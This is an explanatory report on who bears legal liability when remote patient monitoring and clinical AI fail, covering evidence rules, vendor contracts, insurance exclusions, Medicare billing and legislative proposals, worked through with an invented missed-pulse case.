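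In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence before telling jurors to assume it was unfavorable to that party. State courts, which hear most malpractice cases, have their own rules, and some are stricter about careless losses.

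### Getting wearable data into evidence

A party offering the data must authenticate them before jurors can see them, by giving enough evidence that they are what the party claims. For a watch tracing, the patient might testify that she wore the watch that night, and a company witness might explain how the file reached the clinic. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate machine output by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses criticism that this rule confuses authenticity with reliability. A 2025 memo to the federal rules committee warned that abolishing the rule could make simple machine output harder to authenticate.

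Hearsay rules restrict the use of statements made outside court. They can cover a symptom the patient typed into an app or a comment a nurse added, but they generally do not cover a reading that a sensor produced automatically.

The other side can also challenge the data as unreliable. In the best-known ruling, *State v. Dabate* (2025), the Connecticut Supreme Court upheld the use of Fitbit data in a murder case. Richard Dabate had told police that an intruder shot his wife, but her Fitbit recorded her moving around for about an hour after the time he gave, The Independent reported. The court concluded that the evidence supported findings that the state's expert was qualified, that his Fitbit study had been peer reviewed, and that scientists generally accepted the device and had tested it extensively.

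The ruling helps a party prove that a patient was walking at 9 a.m. It is much weaker support for an atrial fibrillation alert or a blood pressure estimate, because each function needs its own evidence of accuracy. FDA clearance would help show accuracy but would not prove that the device worked properly when it recorded the disputed data.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, as quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would require machine-generated evidence, including AI output, to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony when it is offered without an expert. The rule makes an exception for "basic scientific instruments", which would presumably cover a thermometer but probably not software that diagnoses a heart rhythm.

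The committee in charge of the proposed rule sent it back for further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. It would change little in most malpractice cases, because the patient usually needs an expert anyway. A judge can already ask that expert how the software reached its conclusion and exclude an opinion that merely repeats an AI summary.

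## Contracts and insurance

If a verdict requires a clinic to pay a patient for harm from a missed alert, the clinic may recover some of that money from its software vendor or its own insurer. The amount depends largely on the contracts and policies it signed before the incident.

### Vendor terms that shift risk

Many software contracts contain a disclaimer that the service gives no medical advice and that the clinic alone is responsible for clinical decisions. The patient did not sign the contract, so the disclaimer does not stop her from suing the vendor, but it can help the vendor defeat a negligence claim, as HeartWise's license did in *Sampson*.

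A clinic can reasonably accept responsibility for interpreting the tracings it receives, but it should ask for an exception for data that the software loses, delays or changes.

In an indemnity clause, one party agrees to cover another's legal losses. In a balanced contract, each side covers claims caused by its own mistakes. A one-sided clause might make the clinic cover every claim "arising from patient care", which describes nearly any claim about a heart monitor. If the vendor's server dropped an alert and the patient sued only the vendor, the vendor could ask the clinic to pay for its lawyers and any settlement. Many courts will not apply such a clause to the vendor's own negligence unless the wording is clear. The clinic's malpractice insurer might refuse to cover these costs, because policies often exclude liability that the insured took on only by contract.

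Coverys advises health care organizations to have a lawyer check that vendor contracts address liability and indemnification if a device fails. The American Medical Association's new framework on clinical AI divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The framework does not change existing contracts, but a practice could cite it when negotiating new ones.

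The contract should also require the vendor to report faults and updates. An illustrative clause might run:

> The vendor will phone and email the clinic within 24 hours of learning that a fault may have lost, delayed or mislabeled patient data. Within three business days, it will list the patients and dates affected. It will give 30 days' notice of any change to an alert threshold, except for an urgent safety fix. It will keep transmission logs for seven years.

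The list of patients is probably the most useful part, because a notice that "some recordings" went missing leaves the clinic to search hundreds of records. Once the clinic has the list, it has to act on it, and a patient's lawyer will want to know how quickly it did.

### A $100,000 cap and a $1 million loss

A liability cap limits what the vendor must pay the clinic. Vendors often set the cap at the fees the clinic paid over the previous year. If a clinic pays $21 a month for each of 400 patients, the cap would be about $100,000.

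Suppose a patient wins $1 million, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the vendor and 40% to the clinic. In a state where joint liability applies, she collects the full amount from the clinic, which then seeks $600,000 from the vendor. This example leaves out insurance and legal fees.

| Contract | Vendor repays | Clinic bears |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| $100,000 cap | $100,000 | $900,000 |
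| $100,000 cap with an exception for bodily injury | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Clinic indemnifies the vendor for everything | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The cap makes the clinic pay $500,000 for the vendor's mistake. The cap would matter much less in a state where each defendant owes only its own share. There, the patient would have to collect the vendor's $600,000 from the vendor, and the cap does not limit what she can recover.

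A cap on the vendor's liability often applies to all claims under the contract combined. If one software fault injured five patients, a $100,000 cap would come to $20,000 for each. A clinic with any bargaining power should ask for an exception to the cap for bodily injury. If the vendor refuses, a cap equal to the vendor's insurance coverage, perhaps $2 million, is a reasonable second choice, and the clinic should then ask for proof of that insurance every year.

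When a malpractice insurer pays a claim, it normally takes over the clinic's right to recover from the vendor, so a contractual cap on the vendor's liability also limits what the insurer can recover. The clinic should show its insurer the vendor contract before signing.

### What a malpractice policy covers

A malpractice policy normally pays for a lawyer and damages when a patient claims that negligent professional services caused an injury. American physicians commonly buy limits of $1 million per claim and $3 million per year. The doctor or clinic owes anything above the limit. If a cardiologist misses an alert from a monitor he prescribed to a patient in his own state, the claim is ordinary malpractice and the policy should cover it.

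Malpractice coverage is less certain when the patient is in another state. For licensing purposes, states generally treat care as taking place where the patient is. A New York doctor who adjusts a drug for a patient spending the winter in Florida may need a Florida license or an exception, and many policies exclude care the doctor isn't licensed to give. Doctors can easily overlook this when monitoring patients remotely, because the readings look the same wherever the patient is.

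Using a device outside its cleared purpose is usually lawful, and a malpractice policy may well cover it. But some policies exclude experimental treatment, or services that the practice did not mention in its application. A practice that told its insurer it offers office cardiology, and then began monitoring 600 people at home, may not be covered for the home monitoring.

A cyberattack can lead to patient harm that neither a clinic's cyber insurance nor its malpractice insurance covers. Suppose criminals lock a clinic's dashboard for three days and a patient has a stroke after an alert that nobody could open. Cyber insurance typically pays to restore the system and notify patients about stolen data, but it often excludes bodily injury. If the malpractice policy excludes losses from cyberattacks, neither policy would cover a claim over the stroke.

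Staff can also cause a data leak by pasting a patient's readings into a public chatbot. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) warns that insurers are treating such transfers as gross negligence or as a failure to maintain promised security controls, and are refusing to cover the leak.

If a vendor's nurses read the alerts, the clinic's policy may not cover the nurses, and it may or may not cover the clinic's own liability for their mistakes. The clinic should ask its insurer about that liability and check that the vendor has its own malpractice insurance, because general liability or technology insurance might not cover a nurse's clinical judgment.

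### AI exclusions

Insurance policies used to contain little about AI. Insurers increasingly define what they will cover, more often by excluding risks than by explicitly promising to cover them, according to the law firm Fenwick. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, the part of Verisk that drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the forms and predicts that insurers will adopt them quickly.

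Some other exclusions are broader. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* quotes an actual policy that excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. InsureYourAgent's *AI Absolute Exclusion CGL Endorsement Decoded* describes another broad exclusion, filed by the insurer W.R. Berkley in 2024. That site is anonymous, so a clinic should check the description against the form itself.

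| Exclusion | What it excludes | Kind of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47, 2026 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury involving generative AI | Commercial general liability |
| Verisk CG 40 48, 2026 | Only personal and advertising injury involving generative AI | Commercial general liability |
| Verisk CG 35 08, 2026 | Generative AI claims over products and completed work | Products and completed operations liability |
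| W.R. Berkley PC 51380 | Claims arising from the use, deployment or development of AI | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability |
| Wording quoted by Haynes Boone | Claims in any way involving the insured's use of generative AI | Probably professional or management liability, since it refers to a "wrongful act" |

None of these exclusions clearly comes from a physician's malpractice policy. General liability insurance covers accidents such as a fall in the waiting room, and a clinic's policy often already excludes medical care. The Verisk forms may matter more to a clinic when they are in its vendor's policy. A software company whose products liability insurance excludes generative AI might have to use its own funds to indemnify the clinic for a false AI summary.

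The Verisk definition covers systems trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". This clearly includes a language model that writes summaries. It is less clear whether it includes software that only labels a tracing "possible atrial fibrillation". An insurer could argue that the label is a response, while the clinic would argue that the software sorts tracings and doesn't create anything. A clinic can ask for an endorsement stating that the exclusion does not apply to alerts from FDA-reviewed devices.

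The words "in any way involving" could exclude far more. If a doctor misreads a tracing, and a language model wrote a summary that the doctor never opened, the insurer might argue that the claim involves AI. The law firm Shumaker notes that most businesses think of insurance in terms of the harm, while insurers may increasingly ask whether AI contributed to the loss. However, courts read exclusions narrowly, and United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* argues that they will not enforce one so broad that it defeats the policy's purpose. A clinic could fall back on that argument, but it would have to pay lawyers to make it, and negotiating the wording at renewal is cheaper.

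An insurer may resist a claim even if the policy has no AI exclusion. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) suggests that insurers could argue that a professional who relied on unverified AI output, with no supervision, never provided a "professional service". The argument seems weak against a doctor who examined the patient and prescribed a drug, but it would be stronger against a clinic that let software close alerts without anyone reviewing them.

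Some insurers are instead broadening their cover for AI. Counterpart expanded explicit AI cover in its policies for allied health workers in late 2025, according to InsureYourAgent's *Does My Business Insurance Cover AI Errors*.

### When to notify the insurer

An occurrence policy covers injuries that happen while it is in force, however much later the patient sues. A claims-made policy covers claims that patients make while it is in force, as long as the care took place after a "retroactive date" in the policy. The clinic usually has to report the claim while the policy is in force or soon after.

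Suppose a clinic misses an alert in March 2026, the patient has a stroke that month, and she sues in February 2028. Occurrence cover pays under the 2026 policy, whereas claims-made cover pays under the 2028 policy and its terms. If the insurer added an AI exclusion at the 2027 renewal, the clinic could lose cover for a mistake made before the exclusion existed. A doctor who retires or changes insurers in the meantime needs either "tail" cover, which extends the time for reporting claims, or a new policy that keeps the old retroactive date.

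Many claims-made policies let a clinic report an incident before the patient makes a claim. The insurer then treats a later lawsuit over that incident as a claim made on the date of the report. In the example, a report in April 2026 would bring the 2028 lawsuit under the 2026 policy and avoid the exclusion. Other policies accept a report only after a patient has demanded compensation, so the clinic needs to know which kind it has.

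A clinic should notify its insurer as soon as it learns that a missed alert may have contributed to a serious injury, even if it doubts that missing it made a difference. It also has good reason to do so when a lawyer requests the monitoring records, or when a vendor reports that a fault affected a patient who later went to the hospital. If a nurse opens an alert a day late and the patient is well, an internal report is normally enough.

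The notice should identify the patient, the alert, the dates, the injury and the staff involved. It should stick to facts and not guess who was to blame. A letter saying only that "the dashboard had problems in March" may be too vague to count as notice. The clinic may also have to notify its cyber insurer, and the vendor if the contract sets a deadline for indemnity claims.

Late notice is particularly risky under a claims-made policy because courts often enforce the deadline even when the delay didn't harm the insurer. Renewal forms also usually ask about known incidents, and a clinic that leaves out a missed alert gives the insurer a reason to refuse the claim later.

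### What malpractice insurers advise

Coverys tells practices to ask their insurance agent what cover they need for patients' wearables. The practice should put the question in writing and keep the answer. Coverys also recommends enrolling only patients who can operate the device, have any phone and internet access it requires, and can recognize when they need medical care. Staff should ask patients to demonstrate how to use the device, and should record how well they did.

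Sharon Hall advises practices to record the device's exact model, the patient's training, the data received and how the practice responded. She also advises them to decide in advance who maintains the device and who handles a recall. If a vendor handles patient data for the practice, the two may need a business associate agreement, the contract that US privacy law requires for such work. Cassavar teaches patients to save their tracings and suggests sending them through the patient portal. Using the portal would also help in a lawsuit because, unlike a hallway conversation, it records when a message arrived.

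The advice is sensible, but none of the three gives figures on how often wearables lead to claims. The disputes that The Doctors Company and COPIC have described show how monitoring can go wrong, but estimating the likelihood of a claim would require both the number of claims and the number of people monitored. If a vendor promises that monitoring will lower a clinic's malpractice risk, the clinic should ask for both numbers.

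### What Medicare pays for

Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, limits which remote monitoring it pays for. CMS, which runs the program, says in *Telehealth & Remote Monitoring* (2025) that monitoring of physiological readings must be medically necessary for an acute or chronic condition. The patient must consent and already have a relationship with the practice. The device must meet the FDA's definition of a medical device and upload the data automatically, so readings that a patient copies from a wellness ring into an email would not qualify.

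The main codes for 2026, as UTHealth Houston's *Remote Patient Monitoring (RPM)* lists them, are:

| Code | Pays for | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 99453 | Setup and patient education | Initial setup |
| 99445 | Device supply | 2–15 days of data in 30 days |
| 99454 | Device supply | At least 16 days of data in 30 days |
| 99470 | Treatment management | 10–19 minutes in a month |
| 99457 | Treatment management | First 20 minutes in a month |
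| 99458 | Treatment management | Each additional 20 minutes |

Codes 99445 and 99470, new in 2026, let practices bill for shorter monitoring. Both basic management codes, 99470 and 99457, require at least one real-time interaction with the patient.

From 2027, practices must provide a separate visit when monitoring begins (Littrell 2026, *Medicare's final 2027 fee schedule cuts pay*). CMS had also proposed replacing the existing codes with four new ones (UTHealth Houston, *2027 CMS MPFS Proposed Rule*), so practices should check the final code list before sending their January bills.

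### How a bill can become evidence

A bill for supplying a device shows that the clinic arranged to receive the patient's data. A bill for treatment management is stronger evidence of a duty to review the data, because it tells Medicare that clinic staff spent time using them to manage the patient's care. A clinic that billed for treatment management in March would struggle to convince a jury that it never agreed to review that month's readings.

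The bill is weaker evidence of how quickly the clinic had to review an alert. A nurse could complete all 20 required minutes on March 28, after an alert had been waiting for three weeks. The patient would still need expert testimony, the clinic's policy or the patient agreement to show that this delay was too long.

Billing records can also help identify who was responsible for monitoring a patient. Medicare pays only one practitioner per patient for remote monitoring in any 30-day period. If a patient's cardiologist billed for it, the family doctor can point to the bill as evidence that the cardiologist had taken on the monitoring. The bill would not excuse a family doctor who saw a dangerous reading and ignored it.

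Vendors' staff may currently do the monitoring under the billing practitioner's general supervision. CMS planned to stop paying for contractors' work in January 2027 but postponed the change to January 2029 after objections from the virtual care industry (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*). Until then, a clinic that bills for a vendor's work will find it hard to argue that it wasn't responsible for supervising the vendor.

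### Billing for review that nobody did

Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *CMS PFS 2026* (2026) explains that only active work by eligible staff counts toward the required minutes, and that automated alerts without human review do not. If AI software sorts 300 readings overnight and a nurse spends four minutes on the results, the clinic can count only those four minutes.

A lawyer or auditor can compare bills with access logs. In the earlier staffing example, a clinic with 500 patients spent 17.5 hours a week reviewing alerts, or about 76 hours a month. Billing all 500 patients under code 99457 would require at least 10,000 minutes, or 167 hours. Phone calls and other qualifying work might account for the other 91 hours, but the clinic would need records of them. Without those records, a patient suing over one missed alert could use the clinic's bills to argue that it billed for work it had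 not done.

The False Claims Act also lets the government recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, from anyone who knowingly bills it falsely. In June 2025 a monitoring company, Health Wealth Safe, and its owner paid $1.29 million to settle such allegations, according to the Department of Justice's *Remote Patient Monitoring Company Settles False Claims Act Lawsuit for $1.29 Million*. McGuireWoods' *DOJ Targets Remote Patient Monitoring Company in $1.29M FCA Settlement* (2025) adds that the company had allegedly paid kickbacks to physician groups and failed to refund two and a half years of improper claims. A settlement does not prove the allegations, but a clinic that discovers its own billing errors should take the refund allegation seriously. Malpractice insurance generally does not pay for refunds or penalties, though some policies include limited cover for billing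 audits.

Such problems do not appear to be typical. The federal health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) looked for suspicious patterns at 4,639 practices that routinely billed for remote monitoring in 2024. Medicare paid them $536 million for nearly a million patients, Medical Economics reported. HHS OIG found that at 52 of the practices, more than 75% of patients had no treatment management billed all year, compared with less than 1% at most practices. The review flagged fewer than 4% of practices overall, Pivec notes in *Health Headlines*.

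If a practice billed for a patient's device every month but never for managing her treatment, her lawyer would have good reason to ask who was reading her data. The missing management bills would not prove that nobody was, because some patients need less time than the billing codes require. The practice's best answer would be an access log showing regular, brief reviews.

### When other insurers want the data

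A patient who has a stroke after a missed alert may also claim disability benefits, and the disability insurer may ask for the same monitoring records. If he says he can barely walk but his watch recorded 6,000 steps a day, the insurer may use that record to dispute his claim. However, step counts cannot show whether he was in pain or had to rest for hours afterwards, and someone else may have worn the watch.

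A life insurer may investigate whether a patient answered the application honestly, particularly if he died within two years of buying the policy. An atrial fibrillation alert from the month before he applied could start a dispute about whether he knew he had a heart condition. An unconfirmed alert is not a diagnosis, so the wording of the application's questions matters. In an injury lawsuit, such as one over a car crash, the other driver's insurer may seek the patient's activity data through the court.

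US health privacy law generally requires a clinic to have the patient's authorization, or a valid legal demand such as a court order, before it gives records to these insurers. The clinic should release only what the authorization or demand covers. For example, an insurer that requests data from March should not receive three years of sleep data. This law usually does not apply to the maker of a watch the patient bought himself, so the insurer may also try to get the data from the maker or ask the patient to download them. Patients should get legal advice before sending or deleting any data, because they may have a duty to preserve them for their own malpractice claim.

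## Proposals to change who is liable

A clinic and its vendors can use contracts and insurance to shift a loss among themselves, but only a court or legislature can change whom the patient can sue. In late 2026, doctors, hospitals and software companies were each arguing that someone else should bear more of the liability.

An invented case makes the proposals easier to compare. A hospital requires its doctors to read an AI summary at every appointment. A 67-year-old man has connected his own watch to the hospital's app, and one night it records his pulse falling to 28 for several minutes while he sleeps. That can mean the heart's electrical signals are failing. The software gives little weight to devices that patients bought themselves, so it produces the summary "average pulse 71, no concerns". His doctor reads the summary and sends him home without opening the watch data, which are one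 click away. Nine days later he faints on a staircase and suffers a brain injury that a pacemaker would probably have prevented.

Suppose his damages are $1 million and, under present law, a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the software company for the omission, 30% to the hospital for requiring software it never tested with watch data, and 20% to the doctor for not looking. Suppose also that the doctor is a contractor with her own insurance and that each defendant owes only its own share.

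### Protecting doctors who use a tool as intended

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published an issue brief with a framework for dividing responsibility for clinical AI. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the brief builds on the association's earlier guidance about how organizations should govern clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the AMA's central argument: physicians have little control over how companies develop AI or how hospitals deploy it, so they should not have to be the safeguard between the software and the patient. The AMA presents the framework as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation.

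*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Under the policy, hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. An earlier AMA policy, reported by MedTech Dive, held that developers should be responsible for problems with the technology because they are best placed to manage them.

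The watch case shows why the proposal is attractive. The doctor did not choose the software and was not free to ignore it. She could find out what a summary had left out only by reading all the data it was supposed to condense. Making her pay $200,000 does not correct the software, which will omit the next patient's reading too.

The strongest objection to a legal shield here is that she could have found this reading with one click, and a shield would give her less reason to check. The AMA offers a better example in support of a shield, in which a tool makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results and the doctor may have no way to check the data it used.

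Much would also depend on the words "as intended", because the company normally writes the instructions. If the manual requires doctors to review the source data every time, the doctor in the watch case, who did not, might lose her protection. A company could put that instruction in every manual, knowing that few doctors have time to follow it. A legislature could prevent this by protecting use that competent doctors would consider reasonable in the time available.

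The shield could also encourage doctors to trust AI too much. The AMA recognized in a brief on state legislation that physicians might face liability for not using AI as well as for using it. If a law protected only doctors who relied on AI, a doctor who set the summary aside and misread the watch data herself would be exposed to liability, while a colleague who accepted the summary would be protected. Mock jurors tend to punish doctors who reject a correct AI finding, so such a law would give cautious doctors a second reason to accept the AI's output.

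Compulsory insurance has fewer drawbacks. It would help ensure that a liable company could pay, which matters when the vendor is a small firm with few assets, but it would not make a company liable. The law would have to specify what the insurance covers, since a policy that excludes generative AI would be useless to a patient harmed by that technology.

State medical boards have taken nearly the opposite view. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools, while the AMA believed in "shared liability". The argument for the boards' approach is that patients know who their doctor is, and a licensed person who expects to answer for a decision will take care over it. But boards handle discipline, not compensation, and if their rule also governed compensation, a software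 company would have no liability for software that drops readings. Glenn Cohen, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis of AI and malpractice, told Law360 he was surprised by how much the principles emphasized physicians.

### What hospitals and developers say about each other

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because flaws in a "black box" are hard to find. If 200 hospitals use the same summary software, the company can find the omission once and correct it everywhere, whereas each hospital sees only its own patients and may never notice it. This is an argument about monitoring, not liability, but a hospital could use it to argue that the company should pay the hospital's $300,000 as well.

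The argument leaves out the hospital's role. The hospital invited patients to connect their watches and made the summary compulsory. It could have tested the summary by loading an invented record with a pulse of 28 and checking whether that reading appeared. Cohen suggested to Law360 that hospital systems should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly, and this hospital seems a fair example.

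Hospitals are also negotiating with the companies that build the most advanced models. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describing "a standoff" over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Hospitals fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records. Anderson said that in most states health care providers are the liable party when a tool harms a patient. This oversimplifies the law, because a software company can also face a jury, as Cerner did, though patients usually sue providers first.

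Developers can respond that a clinician makes the final decision, an argument that largely defeated the negligence claim against HeartWise. The argument is most persuasive when it rests on what each side knows. A software company has never met the patient and cannot ask whether he has felt faint, while his doctor can. If the company had to pay whenever a patient did badly after it produced a summary, it would be paying for harm caused by his heart disease as well as harm caused by its software, and it might stop selling to clinics with very sick patients.

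This is a good defense for a summary that reports the slow pulse for the doctor to interpret, but a much weaker one for a summary that omits it, because "no concerns" gives the doctor no reason to ask about fainting.

Device makers have concentrated on regulation. Their trade group, AdvaMed, is urging the FDA to keep its current approaches to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid post-sale monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. This position is reasonable for products that can do little harm, but some faults, such as software discarding certain readings, may show up only in ordinary use. If the law required little monitoring and also protected developers from lawsuits, the companies best able to find such faults would have little reason to look for them.

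### The RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act. The bill would, on certain conditions, make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a licensed professional used the product to serve a client.

To qualify for immunity, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The model specification includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's output. The developer may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it can fail and its suitable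 uses. The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and patients could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

The bill closely fits the watch case because its definition of "error" includes a material omission. If the company had published everything required, including a warning that summaries may leave out readings from patients' own devices, the man could not recover the company's $500,000 share. The hospital and doctor would still owe $500,000 between them. In a state where the jury could divide fault only between those two, the hospital would pay $600,000 and the doctor $400,000 at the same 30:20 ratio.

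In VentureBeat, Lummis defends the bill by saying that AI companies should not "write the rules in the shadows". PYMNTS explains that developers could claim immunity only if they released information that professionals can use. The bill also limits the protection to products that licensed professionals use. The exchange has some appeal because disclosure could help prevent injuries, which is better than compensating patients afterwards. A doctor who knew that the software gave little weight to data from watches would know when to check that data directly. However, a doctor with 20 appointments a day will not study a model card. The hospital's purchasing staff might, but the patient would lose half his compensation whether or not they did.

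The bill's duty to update is limited. A developer that discovers a serious new fault has 30 days to revise its documents, and it must disclose the fault but need not correct it. Suppose the company learns about the missing readings on March 1 and publishes nothing. It keeps its immunity if the man is injured on March 20, but loses it if he is injured on April 12, after the March 31 deadline, and the missing update caused the injury. A patient might argue that leaving a known and dangerous fault in place for months was reckless, but he would have to prove it.

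The bill's definition of "developer" also includes anyone who modifies an AI product or offers it under their own name. A hospital that adjusted the summary and put its logo on it might therefore claim immunity too, if it published the required documents, which would leave the patient with only the doctor's $200,000.

Congress has not passed the bill. PolicySoup's tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*, listed it in mid-2026 as still in a Senate committee. The start date in the bill's text, December 1, 2025, has gone by.

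### Other bills and Europe's abandoned directive

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, has nearly the opposite aim. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people bring product liability claims against developers under federal law. The man in the watch case would not have to argue that a summary is a product, but he would still have to prove that it was defective and caused his injury. The bill would not change the shares in the example.

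California has already made a narrower change. Since January 2026, a state law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The software company could not avoid liability by arguing that its model omitted the pulse autonomously, but it could still argue that the doctor was at fault.

Another federal bill, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it. The bill would not settle who pays when the software prescribes the wrong drug. By contrast, the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announces a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

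In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove. A court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, it could also have presumed that a defendant's breach of a relevant duty of care caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

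Patients like the man with the watch may have lost little. The proposal's introductory text excluded cases in which AI only informed or advised a human who then made the decision, on the theory that ordinary negligence law could handle them. A doctor read the AI summary and sent the man home, so his claim would probably have fallen outside the directive. He could still sue the company under the new EU product liability rules, and the hospital or doctor under national negligence law.

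### Utah and the survey on autonomous prescribing

Utah is running a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals for chronic conditions, taking on more of the decision than a summary does. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs. Tanner reports that Anderson told an audience at a *Newsweek* event that Utah was considering shared liability and that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson thought this might be a sign that technology companies were beginning to accept some liability.

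A malpractice policy is better evidence of this than a public statement, because the company presumably pays for it. An insurer that may have to pay for errors also has a reason to examine the software before setting a price. But insurance covers only what the company legally owes, and Anderson did not describe how Utah would divide the liability. Whether shared liability helps doctors depends on that division. If a shared-liability law split the loss in the watch case equally among the three defendants, the doctor would pay about $333,000, which is more than under present law.

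LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US prescribers about AI that prescribes without a clinician reviewing each decision. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. It fell to 14% for the same refills for patients with complex conditions, and was about 5% or less for all new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. About two thirds said they would not permit AI prescribing unless the software stopped and sent the case to a clinician whenever its confidence was too low.

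The survey then described four cases in which AI issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. In two, the software did not alert anyone. In the other two, it showed the clinician its confidence level, and the clinician reviewed the case and agreed. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. In all four cases, their average ratings were higher for the developer, regulator and health system than for the clinician and patient.

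The low figure for individuals in that comparison averages the clinician with the patient, whom respondents held least responsible every time, so it does not show that they excused the clinician. LaRocco and colleagues also conclude that clinicians accept more liability when the software communicates its uncertainty. But in those cases the clinician had also approved the prescription, which is an obvious reason to hold them more responsible. When respondents compared two approved prescriptions, they rated the clinician's responsibility only 0.16 points lower if the software had been confident than if it had been unsure.

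The cases without an alert are closer to the watch case, because the doctor had no warning that a reading was missing. Respondents gave the developer 0.29 points more responsibility when the software was wrong with high confidence than when it was wrong with low confidence. A summary of "No concerns" is a confident mistake, so respondents might well blame the software company for it, although nobody asked them about summaries.

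The clinicians did not want developers to have more control in return. Only 5.3% thought AI companies should be primarily responsible for setting the confidence level at which software refers a case to a clinician, while 59.5% preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body representing several groups. Giving the decision to one of these bodies may be sensible medically, but it complicates liability because a company could blame the body that set the level.

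Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong objections may have been more likely to answer. Clinicians also have an interest in who is liable, and one wrote that providers who take on liability "should be compensated". The survey is useful evidence of what would make these clinicians refuse a tool, but a legislature would need other reasons for deciding who should pay.

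### Compensation without proof of fault

A no-fault scheme pays injured patients from a fund without requiring proof of negligence. The best-known example, New Zealand's accident compensation system, covers injuries from medical treatment, including some failures to diagnose or treat, and replaces up to 80% of lost earnings. In return, patients generally cannot sue for compensatory damages. The United States has smaller schemes, including a federal fund for vaccine injuries and funds in Virginia and Florida for certain severe birth injuries.

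The argument for such a fund is strong when several companies have handled the data. Medical Brief quotes Cohen's warning that patients may struggle to find out how an AI product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design or to prove that the product caused their injury. The defendants may blame one another, and their contracts may have shifted liability among them. A fund could pay the man with the watch while the hospital and the software company are still disputing who is liable.

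He would still have to show that the missed treatment, and not his heart disease alone, caused his injury, so a no-fault scheme removes only part of the dispute. It might also pay him less. Suppose a fund would pay $600,000 for his injury, and one in 100,000 monitored patients has a similar injury each year. A yearly fee of $6 per monitored patient would cover the payments. If five times as many people qualified because they no longer had to prove negligence, the fee would be $30, before administrative costs.

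A flat fee would do little to prevent errors, since a company whose software missed many readings would pay the same as a careful one. The fund could charge more to companies and hospitals with worse records, but it would then have to investigate who caused each injury, which would reduce the savings.

### Who would pay for the missing reading

The table applies the main proposals to the $1 million injury. The fourth row extends the hospitals' argument beyond what they have said publicly, and the fifth is based on Ehrenfeld's description of the medical boards' principles.

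| Rule | Company pays | Hospital pays | Doctor pays | Patient receives | Who has most reason to prevent the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | Company |
| Doctor protected, hospital takes on her share | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | Company and hospital |
| Doctor protected, nobody takes on her share | $500,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $800,000 | Company |
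| Company takes on the hospital's share | $800,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | Company |
| Doctor solely liable | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Doctor |
| RISE Act, conditions met | $0 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | Hospital |
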